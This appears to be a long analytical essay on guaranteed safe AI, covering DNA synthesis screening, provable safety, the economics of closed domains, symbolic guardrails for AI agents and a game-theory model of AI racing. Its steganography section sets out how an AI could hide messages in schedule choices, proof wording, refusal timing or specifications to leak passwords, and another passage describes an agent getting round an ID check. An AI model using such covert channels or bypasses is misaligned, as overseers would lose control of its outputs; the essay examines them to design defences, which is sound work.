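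Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a proof is necessary. They infer from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is reasonable for a computer, because engineers can write down all of its rules. But biologists have only a partial description of the body, so a missing proof may just mean that the sequence would harm some imaginary body that fits everything they have written down. A synthesizer that required a proof would therefore reject almost every order, including harmless ones.

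A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he had attacked the wrong proposal. Nobody needs to simulate a body to check a narrower property, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The reply is fair for properties this narrow. Comparing a sequence with a list is a finite calculation on text, and engineers could plausibly verify a machine that does it, much as they verify that a motor stops when its guard is open. However, Dickson also quotes a passage from the same paper in which Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk of harmful applications for any sequence, which is much closer to what he criticised. The reply also doesn't answer his objection to Tegmark and Omohundro, who used the broader wording "safe for humans".

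The narrow property guarantees only that the machine won't make anything the list covers, and a new hazard may not resemble anything on the list. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that AI-assisted design puts more strain on screening that relies on similarity.

Ammann suggests something in between. She argues that scientists can guarantee a virus won't infect people by checking each protein it encodes against each protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This would require a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. The check wouldn't miss a dangerous virus, because it treats every virus that can enter a cell as dangerous, whether or not it would make anyone ill. Ammann accepts that it would also exclude some helpful gene therapies. Her longer-term plan is to find an antibody against each dangerous sequence, refuse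 to synthesize those for which nobody can find one, and monitor the environment for the rest. She says this is too hard for current capabilities.

Her proposal has the right logical form, and it answers the objection about simulating 36 trillion cells. But it still requires proof that two proteins will not interact. A prediction that is usually right would not be enough, for the same reason that an accurate digital twin is not enough. The proposal also covers only sequences that encode a virus. Dickson points out that a sequence can be harmful in other ways, and toxins, for example, would need a separate rule.

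The owner of a closed facility can list what its synthesizer may make instead of what it must not make, a simpler option that the debate mostly overlooks. A plant that produces insulin needs only a few sequences, all studied for decades. The proof then has to show only that the synthesizer makes nothing else, and experience provides the evidence that those products are safe. This approach would be useless to a laboratory whose purpose is to find new sequences.

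### What synthesis screening covers in 2026

In practice, policy relies on nucleic acid screening. American rules began as voluntary guidance in 2010, and a revised version later became a condition of federal funding until a 2025 executive order overrode it, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

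The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, summarises in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers have to verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening systems by trying to defeat them. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

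New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use. This is close to the hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted, except that authorisation depends on screening rather than a proof.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It also doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in a news report by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. NIST's duties depend on funding that it may not get. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep selling in the United States.

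Even the field's own targets for screening fall well short of a guarantee. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of companies to screen their orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Meeting these targets would make misuse harder, but a closed laboratory whose safety proof assumes outside screening would need rates much closer to 100%.

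Another approach is to make a product's origin recognisable. Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept called SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A watermark could help a DNA supplier identify which system designed a protein, but it isn't evidence that the protein is safe. Watermarking is possible only because the designer can choose among many different sequences that do the same job, and an AI could use that same freedom to send a message of its own.

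### Limiting the information in an answer

Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking output is called steganography. An AI in a closed domain might use it to pass instructions to another AI outside, or to leak the plant's passwords, even though every output satisfies the safety specification.

Suppose a dispatcher may choose any of 1,024 acceptable schedules. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, each choice can carry up to 10 bits of information to anyone who knows the code. At one schedule every five minutes, the dispatcher makes 288 choices a day and can send 2,880 bits, or 360 bytes, which is enough for several passwords. In a year it can send about 131 kilobytes, which is enough for a useful program.

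Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so each decision carries at most one bit. In the three-bus grid, for example, any output g₁ from 40 to 50 MW at bus 1 is secure. If the AI can set g₁ to the nearest 0.01 MW, it has 1,001 choices, or almost 10 bits. But if the answer must be the cheapest secure dispatch, only g₁ = 50 is correct, because every megawatt moved from bus 2 to bus 1 saves £30 an hour.

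The dispatcher can still send 288 bits a day by refusing at chosen times. Operators can reduce this further by taking it out of service after its second refusal in a day. On any day when it stays in service, it has either never refused or refused once, at one of 288 times. That makes 289 possible patterns, or about 8.2 bits.

For a real grid, proving that a schedule is the cheapest may be too hard, and several schedules may cost the same. A fixed rule can settle ties, for example by preferring the lowest output at the first generator, then at the second, and so on. Ammann also allows a looser version that limits how much information the AI's choice can carry. If the three-bus dispatcher only has to be within £3 an hour of the lowest cost, g₁ can be anywhere from 49.90 to 50.00 MW. That leaves 11 choices, which can carry about 3.5 bits of information.

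The limit has to apply to everything that leaves. A proof of uniqueness can usually be written in many ways, so the AI could hide a message in how it writes the proof. The proof should therefore go only to the checker. The software should also release answers at fixed times, or the AI could send information by varying its delays. More subtly, if the AI helped to write the specification, as it would in Dalrymple's workflow, it could propose a question whose only correct answer contains a message.

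These measures limit what the AI can communicate, but not how much harm an answer can do. Even a one-bit answer can determine whether someone opens a dam. If someone in 1930 had asked for the cheapest non-flammable, non-toxic refrigerant in a catalogue, the unique and provably correct answer might have been a chlorofluorocarbon, a type of chemical later found to damage the ozone layer.

These safeguards also help least with ordinary writing. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 500-word report can carry about 3,000 bits, slightly more than a system could convey in a day by choosing freely among schedules. A report seldom has a single correct version, and nobody has a sound model of how readers will react to it. Ammann herself doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots. An operator who wants a guarantee should probably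 accept only a number or a choice from a short list, without an explanation.

### Does a tool turn into an agent?

Some people hope to avoid the dangers of autonomous AI by building only tools, which answer questions and leave the decisions to humans. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable. Once a tool is available, someone will ask it for the best action to take, in the form of commands for a robot, and write a short program around it:

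1. Report the current situation to the tool.
2. Ask which action would best achieve the goal.
3. Carry out that action.
4. Go back to step 1.

The tool hasn't changed, but together with the program it pursues a goal over time, which is what an agent does. Hatfield-Dodds describes the difference between a tool and an agent as "a trivial for-loop", the few lines of code that make a computer repeat something. If this is right, proofs about the tool do little to limit what people can build with it.

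The argument is weak against a verified dispatcher. The dispatcher already runs in a loop, and its safety proof covers that loop. It also computes only how much each generator should produce given the demand, the prices and the state of the lines, so nobody can use it to find out how to operate a robot.

People can still misuse the dispatcher. Suppose the owner of the generator at bus 2 gets a copy and writes a program that tries higher and higher prices. The program soon finds that the dispatcher buys 40 MW from bus 2 at any price, because N-1 security requires it. If the owner charges £500 per MWh instead of £50, the hourly cost rises from £3,000 to £21,000. Every dispatch is still secure and every proof still holds, since the specification doesn't cover bills. This abuse would be serious but familiar, and a regulator can cap the price.

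A laboratory that designs molecules on request is much more exposed, because customers can specify almost any property and so use it for a huge number of purposes. A customer's program could request a molecule, test it, report the result and request a better one, hundreds of times. Each request might look reasonable on its own, and the goal would be in the customer's program, where the laboratory's gatekeeper can't inspect it. A proof that the laboratory's robots never overfill a vessel would still hold, but it wouldn't cover what the customer does with the molecules.

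The laboratory can defend itself by keeping the design tool inside and selling only finished molecules that its staff have reviewed. A customer can still test one molecule and order another, so the loop remains, but it is much slower. A program that can query the design tool once a second gets 86,400 rounds a day, while a customer who waits a week for each delivery gets 52 a year, and a person looks at every order. The difficulty is commercial, because many customers would pay more for access to the design tool than for any single molecule it produced.

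## How much of AI's economic value can be had in closed domains?

A laboratory that sells finished molecules but keeps its design tool inside gives up income in exchange for a guarantee. Using capable AI only in closed domains would mean making the same trade on a far larger scale, and critics consider this the main weakness of the approach. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the workshop participant who called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", complains in the comments on *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that advocates defend its feasibility by talking about "well-understood closed domains", which exclude ordinary language, but defend its importance by talking about the need for rigorous guarantees for AI in general. He concedes that these are often different advocates. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work would be covered if very capable AI were limited to tasks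 where people can prove that an answer is correct and unique.

Ammann's post gives a partial answer, though it doesn't estimate what fraction of the value closed domains could provide. She argues that each application may be narrow, but the same workflow of modelling, specifying and proving can produce many of them. She gives electricity grids, supply chains and research processes as examples, and thinks more domains are suitable than people expect. She excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out over a large population, and she accepts that chatbots are out of reach.

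Hatfield-Dodds expects closed domains to capture too little of AI's economic value. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that explicit, verified software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. The work that verified software can't do is a "residual", and somebody still has to deal with its risks. The size of that residual can be roughly estimated from what the economy produces and what people use AI for.

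### Counting by sector

In the United States, manufacturing makes up about 10% of national output. Utilities contribute about 1.5%, mining and oil extraction another 1.5%, research services 1% and warehousing 0.5%, for a total of 14.5%. If engineers could enclose all of these sectors, and AI reduced costs by the same proportion in every part of the economy, closed domains would provide 14.5% of AI's economic benefit.

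This is probably too high, because controlling equipment is a small part of what these businesses spend. Suppose cooling accounts for a tenth of a data centre's running costs and AI saves 30% of it. Total costs then fall by 3%. If AI saves 3% in the closed sectors and 15% in the rest of the economy, where it can take over office work, the closed share of the benefit is

(14.5 × 3) / (14.5 × 3 + 85.5 × 15) ≈ 3%.

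A manufacturer's accountants and sales staff don't work in a closed domain either.

On the other hand, every other sector buys electricity and manufactured goods. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that a small gain in an industry's efficiency raises national output in proportion to the industry's sales, which are larger than its contribution to output because they include the cost of materials. American manufacturers' sales equal about 25% of national output, and the other four closed sectors add about 7%. But other industries' sales also exceed their contributions to output, and all industries' sales together equal about 180% of national output. The closed sectors' share of total sales is therefore 32/180, or about 18%, which is only slightly more than 14.5%.

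Hulten's result applies to small changes, so it leaves out disasters. The Iberian blackout stopped work in nearly every sector, and an AI that prevented the next one would protect output worth far more than the electricity industry's sales. Some closed domains, such as automated greenhouses and the heating systems of office buildings, lie outside these five sectors. On the other hand, many factories have too many people in them to count as closed.

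This method therefore gives a range of about 3% to 18%. Even at the low end, a 3% saving in sectors that produce 14.5% of output is worth about 0.4% of American output, or roughly $130 billion a year. Dalrymple asked only for benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds from a first application. Closed domains are clearly worth having, and the objection is about how much of AI's economic value they leave out.

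### Counting by use

The Economic Index is Anthropic's regular study of how people use its model Claude. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of use but only 4% of American jobs. Transport, construction and food preparation are under-represented. In chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, about a third of conversations produce explanations, guidance and the like. Another third produce documents and other written work, and about a sixth produce code or other technical work.

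Most of this output is read by people, and that is the kind of output a closed domain is least able to allow. As a workaround, one reader of Ammann's post suggests assuming that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N bits of information, and no longer using the AI before it has sent that many. The reader admits that nobody knows a good value for N, and if N is small, ordinary writing would soon reach the limit.

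In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) classified 42% of Claude conversations in February as personal and 12% as coursework, leaving 46% for work. As a rough estimate, if the five closed sectors accounted for 14.5% of that work, their share of all conversations would be 0.46 × 14.5%, or about 7%. If only one in ten of those conversations helped someone design or run equipment, such conversations would make up about 0.7% of the total. Both assumptions are guesses, and the 14.5% is probably too high, since people who work with their hands use Claude less than people who work at a desk.

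Laboratories look more promising, but scientists mostly use Claude away from the bench. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the research sessions Anthropic examined. An analysis normally produces a conclusion for a person to read, so it is closer to advice than to a command for a robot.

The number of conversations is also a poor guide to revenue, because some cost far more than others. Anthropic measures each conversation's computation in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers who build on Claude pay by the token. A conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation uses about a fifth as many. Counting by spending would therefore give software more weight and casual questions less, but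 it probably wouldn't give factories much more. Anthropic highlights sales outreach and financial trading among the automated uses that at least doubled their share of developers' traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. Both are open-world action, since they depend on how strangers and markets respond.

These figures cover one company's general-purpose model and exclude specialised controllers, such as the one that runs Google's cooling plants. Robots may also become a much larger part of the AI business. The usage method is therefore a better guide to the present than to what closed domains could eventually provide. The two methods give a range from below 1% to about 18%, and the more realistic assumptions mostly give less than 10%.

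### Software and mathematics

The 30% of Claude use that involves computing and mathematics is hard to classify as closed or open. Programs and theorems are formal objects with completely known rules, but nothing physical encloses them.

Mathematics suits the approach almost perfectly. The theorem's statement is the specification, and its proof is the certificate, which a small program can check. There is no world model to get wrong, because a theorem about whole numbers doesn't depend on the physical world. The main remaining danger is that someone writes a statement that differs from what they meant.

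Software is more mixed. Ammann thinks securing critical software would be a major achievement even if guarantees never extended to physical systems. She points to seL4, an operating system core that engineers have fully verified, and to a programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, that used formal methods to eliminate exploitable bugs. Both took a great deal of expert labour, which she expects AI to replace. As evidence, she cited a set of competition mathematics problems on which AI systems had improved from solving 26% to 63% within a year. They have since improved far beyond that.

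Steve Omohundro goes further in the comments, arguing that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find and exploit the flaws. If he is right, the value of today's unverified software is less secure than it looks. That is a good reason to verify more software, but it doesn't expand the part of the economy where verification is possible.

A lot of valuable software has no complete specification. Nobody can write a formula for a good website, for example, though developers can prove that a payment program never charges a customer twice. Anthropic rated from 1 to 5 how much Claude decides for itself in each kind of task. Calculations, translations and simple questions scored lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest. Tasks with more autonomy also tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68 across types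 of output. This suggests that people use the most computation on tasks with many acceptable answers, where Ammann's proof of uniqueness is hardest to apply.

If developers could fully specify a third of the computing and mathematical work, which is a fairly optimistic assumption, the estimate from usage would rise by 10 percentage points. That is more than all the physical domains contribute, though the proofs still wouldn't cover other people's systems.

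### Enforcing some rules in open settings

Some guarantees don't require a closed physical system. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that do one kind of job with a few tools, such as an agent that handles an airline's bookings but can't browse the internet or run programs of its own. Hong and colleagues put a "symbolic guardrail" around each tool, ordinary code that checks a requested action against a fixed rule before carrying it out. For example, if a customer has already flown part of a trip, the code blocks the cancellation of the ticket, whatever the AI has concluded from the conversation.

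Code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 rules for an airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. All but five of those 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking a request's details, asking the user to confirm, or sending a fixed message. The table compares the agents' results with and without guardrails when they ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Agent | Rules that code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, guardrails |
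|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

All these agents had the rules in their instructions and still broke them. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical assistant, it broke a rule in 62% of tasks, or 78% with a less restricted set of tools. An older model, GPT-4o, broke the airline's rules in 52% of tasks, so better models help. But a lower average rate isn't enough for a company that can't tolerate a single leaked database.

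The violation rate with guardrails was zero because Hong and colleagues counted only violations of the rules that the guardrails enforced. The more informative result is that the agents completed at least as many tasks with guardrails as without them. The airline agent's gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the other two gains are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the explanation given with a refusal lets the agent try a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong one.

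The evidence has some weaknesses. A language model wrote the medical rules, and the researchers left ten of the enforceable ones out of the test because they lacked the medical knowledge those rules required. In one of their examples, the code cancels a ticket only if the user's ID matches the owner's, but the AI supplies the user's ID. This check catches accidental mistakes, but an AI could still deliberately cancel a stranger's ticket by looking up the owner's ID and supplying that. The ID should come from a login system that the AI can't influence, just as the tank needs a gauge that the AI can't write to.

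The rules that code could not enforce mostly concern conversation and judgement, such as keeping a suitable tone, not inventing information, and recognising when a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. An airline can therefore guarantee that its agent never cancels a flight already flown, but not that it never misleads a passenger. The 74% figure is also a share of the rules, which may be very different from the share of the risk.

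Even so, this is probably the best answer to the objection based on economic value. Customer service and medical administration both fall outside the five closed sectors, and companies there can have real guarantees about particular actions at little cost, though they still have to limit the agent's job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for AI agents and found only five with checkable rules that applied across tasks, all of them for agents with a narrow job.

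### Driving without a proof

Waymo's driverless taxis drive among pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks, and their safety case relies on statistics. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and Waymo had about 185. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that the distance was 271 million miles and cautions that the result depends on the method of comparison.

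An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, by 68% according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, enough to put its true rate between roughly 1.0 and 1.6 at 95% confidence, so chance can't explain the difference.

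Despite the good average, Waymo's cars repeatedly made the same mistake on freeways. In April 2026, they drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco area, after which the company suspended freeway driving and recalled about 4,000 cars. Freeway rides resumed gradually from 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

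On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident. It then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

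Both the injury record and the ban make sense, because a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count, however much it endangers the workers. Also, most of the 271 million miles were probably on ordinary streets, since Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and suspended them for more than two months in 2026.

Proving that a car never enters a closed road would require a formula for recognising every closure from camera images, the same difficulty as picking the right bracket from a heap. Road authorities could make this easier by entering each closure in a shared database before work begins. Code in the car could then block it from taking any ramp listed as closed, much as the airline's code blocks the cancellation of a flight already flown, but the guarantee wouldn't cover a closure that nobody entered.

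Regulators already set some limits on where driverless cars may go. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) refers to an "operational design domain", the places and conditions for which a service has approval. This is a kind of boundary, but it doesn't list everything a car might meet inside it.

A rule that allowed only proven systems would have kept Waymo off the road. If the company's comparison is right, there would have been about 841 more crashes causing injuries. Such a rule can therefore reduce safety as well as economic value.

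### Which AI would the restriction cover?

Statistics can measure how safe self-driving taxis are because crashes are common enough to count and each one does limited damage. But nobody can measure the rate of a disaster that must not happen even once. Ammann wants guaranteed safe AI mainly for systems that pose that kind of danger, such as those able to manipulate people, copy themselves out of a developer's control or improve themselves.

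Confining only the stronger AI systems to closed domains could preserve much more value than confining all of them. Suppose AI could eventually produce 100 units of value a year, 60 from systems safe enough for ordinary use and 40 from stronger ones, and that a tenth of the value in each case comes from closed domains. Confining all AI to closed domains would leave 10 units a year, while confining only the stronger systems would leave 64 (60 + 4).

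The saving depends on where Ammann's threshold is set. Hatfield-Dodds objected to advocates who demand guarantees for "current or near-future AI", and the break-out during OpenAI's July tests suggests that some current models are already near that threshold. If those models belong among the stronger systems, the 60 units shrink and the loss rises back towards 90.

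## Would competing companies and states accept the restriction?

A company that used its strongest AI only in closed domains would lose income. Its rivals could sell AI for everything else, spend the money on better models and end up in control of the technology. States face the same problem and must also consider their military strength. Even people who consider unrestricted AI dangerous may therefore refuse to hold back alone.

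Dalrymple hoped that ARIA's programme would change this calculation. He wanted to persuade companies and governments that restricted AI could make it safe to release superhuman AI within 15 years, and that it would meanwhile provide more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value. He expected this to create a "new, cooperative Nash equilibrium", an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An appendix to ARIA's original *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) gives the calculation behind this claim.

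### A game with two players

Two players (companies or states) each choose between safe design and mainstream AI. Safe design means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. Winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident. An accident is worth 0 to both players, whoever causes it.

Winning with safe design is worth α, which depends on three numbers. The share of value that a player keeps during the restricted period is α₀, and the length of that period in years is T. The discount factor γ is the present value of receiving 1 a year from now. ARIA used the American central bank's interest rate at the time, 5.33%, which makes γ = 1/1.0533. Then

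α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

The term 1 − γᵀ is the fraction of all discounted future value that falls within the restricted period, and the player keeps only α₀ of that portion. The player keeps all of the remaining γᵀ, which comes later. ARIA estimated α₀ = 16.9% and T = 10 years for a successful programme. About 40.5% of the value then falls within the ten years and 59.5% after them, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66.

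The other parameters are:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50%, and safe design with probability 0.6%.
- If both players make the same choice, each wins half the time. A player that restricts itself alone wins 5% of the time.
- A player that loses to mainstream AI gets 10% of what the winner gets. A player that loses to safe design gets 99%, because ARIA assumes that such a winner would share.

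These give the following expected payoffs.

| | Rival restricts | Rival doesn't restrict |
|---|---|---|
| You restrict | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You don't restrict | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, a player that defects alone wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which is worth 0.475. The races it loses to its safer rival add 0.03, for a total of 0.51.

You do better by restricting if your rival restricts (0.66 against 0.51) and by racing if your rival doesn't (0.28 against 0.08). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. As *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains, a stag hunt has two equilibria, and both players prefer the cooperative one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

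Even if both players prefer the outcome where both accept the restriction, they may not reach it. With ARIA's payoffs, a player should accept the restriction only if it is at least 57% sure that its rival will too.

### How much depends on the value of closed domains?

Mutual restriction is an equilibrium if the payoff from restricting together exceeds the payoff from defecting alone. If p is the probability that mainstream AI causes an accident, and the other parameters stay as they are, this means

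0.989α > 0.95(1 − p) + 0.049α,

which simplifies to α > 1.01(1 − p). In other words, the share of value that a player keeps must be slightly larger than the chance that mainstream AI turns out safely. With p = 50%, α must exceed about 0.505.

At T = 10, α is at least 0.595 even if closed domains are worth nothing, because most of the discounted value comes after the restriction ends. The table gives the smallest α₀ that makes mutual restriction stable in other cases.

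| Length of restriction | Accident risk 50% | Accident risk 30% | Accident risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| 10 years | 0% | 28% | 78% |
| 15 years | 9% | 46% | 83% |
| Permanent | 51% | 71% | 91% |

Dalrymple's two thresholds are therefore slightly too generous. If closed domains provide only 5% of the value, the restriction has to end after about 14 years, not 15.

The rough estimates of closed domains' share of the economy ranged from below 1% to about 18%. Across that range, with a ten-year restriction, the accident risk needed to make cooperation stable falls only from about 41% to 34%. Beliefs about risk matter much more. If both players think the risk is 10%, ARIA's values for α₀ and T produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting alone yields 0.89 and restricting together yields 0.66.

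ARIA calls its 50% figure "minimally confident", meaning halfway between certain safety and certain disaster. It didn't derive the figure from evidence about AI. The appendix also shows that as the assumed risk rises, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. At very high risk the conflict disappears, and each side chooses restriction regardless of what the other does. In an author comment, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* adds that both sides may prefer racing to a mutual pause if they believe the risk is very low.

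The assumptions about the discount rate and how much a winner shares with its rival are nearly as important. At a discount rate of 10%, which is closer to what investors expect from a company, ARIA's ten-year restriction is stable only if the accident risk exceeds 52%. At 1%, a rate ARIA uses for the distant future, a 9% risk is enough. Governments that plan for the long term could therefore keep an agreement that companies would break. If a winner with safe design left its rival only 10%, as a mainstream winner does, closed domains would have to provide about 70% of AI's value for a ten-year restriction to be stable.

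The argument also assumes that the restriction ends. If it were permanent, closed domains would have to provide more than half of AI's value even at ARIA's level of risk, far more than any of the estimates. The economic objection, which is weak against a temporary restriction, would then be strong. The model assumes rather than shows that safe design could end the dangerous period.

### More rivals, armies and faster research

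With more players, cooperation becomes harder to trust. Suppose a company has five rivals, each decides independently, and a single defector does as much damage as in the two-player game. To be 57% sure that all five will restrict, the company has to be about 89% sure of each one.

The model also leaves out secret cheating. At ARIA's level of risk this hardly matters, since a player that trusts its rival gains nothing by defecting. But suppose both players think the risk is 10%, promise to restrict, and one of them cheats. The cheater gets 0.89 if its rival never finds out, but only 0.50 if the rival finds out early enough to race on equal terms. Keeping the promise would give it 0.66, so cheating is worthwhile unless the rival has at least a 59% chance of discovering it in time.

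Military value gives states a reason to race. War is about as far from a closed domain as possible, because the enemy looks for whatever a planner's model has left out. ARIA measures value in economic terms, so its payoffs leave out military dominance. If dominance made winning with mainstream AI worth 31% more to a state than ARIA's model assumes, the state would gain by defecting even at a 50% risk of an accident. Fear of losing has less effect, because even if losing were as bad as an accident, a state would have to be 59% sure that its rival would accept the restriction, instead of 57%.

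AI research may be the most serious omission. Training a stronger model doesn't fit in a closed domain, because it produces another general-purpose system, and nobody can bound that system's later effects. A side that accepted the restriction would give up using its best AI to build better AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At that rate, a side that gave up this help for ten years would do ten years' research while its rival did almost twenty. ARIA allows for a large disadvantage by giving the restricted side only a 5% chance of winning, but it doesn't model how the gap grows.

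AI might also shorten the restriction by helping engineers write models and find proofs. Shortening it could matter more than finding further uses for closed domains. If closed domains provide nothing, cutting the restriction from 15 years to 10 raises α as much as keeping it at 15 years and increasing α₀ from zero to 25%.

### Could proofs let rivals trust each other?

A shared system for checking proofs might give competitors the trust they lack. Dalrymple describes the programme's modelling language and proof checker as the platform for "a global assurance mechanism", through which companies and states would check certificates from each other's AI systems against agreed rules. He wanted the software to be open-source because patents and licences would hinder this.

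Chinese engineers could run the proof checker themselves, so they wouldn't need to trust the American engineers who supplied the proof. With ordinary safety tests, they would have to trust whoever chose the tests and reported the results. In a stag hunt, a proof that both sides can check could raise a player's confidence in the other's cooperation above 57% without changing the payoffs.

A certificate can show that an AI controller keeps a declared power station within its limits, but not that the same country has no unrestricted AI in an undeclared building. An agreement to use powerful AI only in closed domains covers everything a country does, so the country's rivals would also have to account for its computer chips. The operator of a data centre could perhaps prove that it had used no more than an agreed amount of computation for training, but someone would still have to establish that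 there were no other data centres.

Inspection would also conflict with secrecy, because to judge whether a world model fits a foreign power station, inspectors need details that the station's owner has to keep from attackers. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why, could hide the details of the controller and the certificate. But if it also hid the world model, nobody outside could tell whether the model had left out something like the tank's second pipe.

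Certificates are therefore a useful addition to inspections, but not a substitute. Within one country, a government can also make defection illegal. If everyone puts the accident risk at 10%, restriction would be stable if defectors were sure to face a penalty worth slightly more than 0.23, the difference between 0.89 and 0.66. Rival states have no government above them to impose such a penalty.

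### What companies and legislators proposed in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. This definition does not cover where people may use the systems.

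In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He commits Anthropic only to the first step, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third requires coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, so his plan relies on people for the verification that Dalrymple assigned to proofs.

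Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day with Amodei's call to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive had already dissented and the American and Chinese governments didn't take up the idea. This looks like a stag hunt, in which several companies would slow down if the others did, though their public support is weak evidence of that because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by persuading its rivals to hold back. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for the slowdown, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

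The sacrifices companies make are better evidence. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with a waiting period before a new frontier model could help improve its successors. He suggested 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14. The Straits Times attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a real sacrifice but a small one compared with ten years in closed domains. However, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress.

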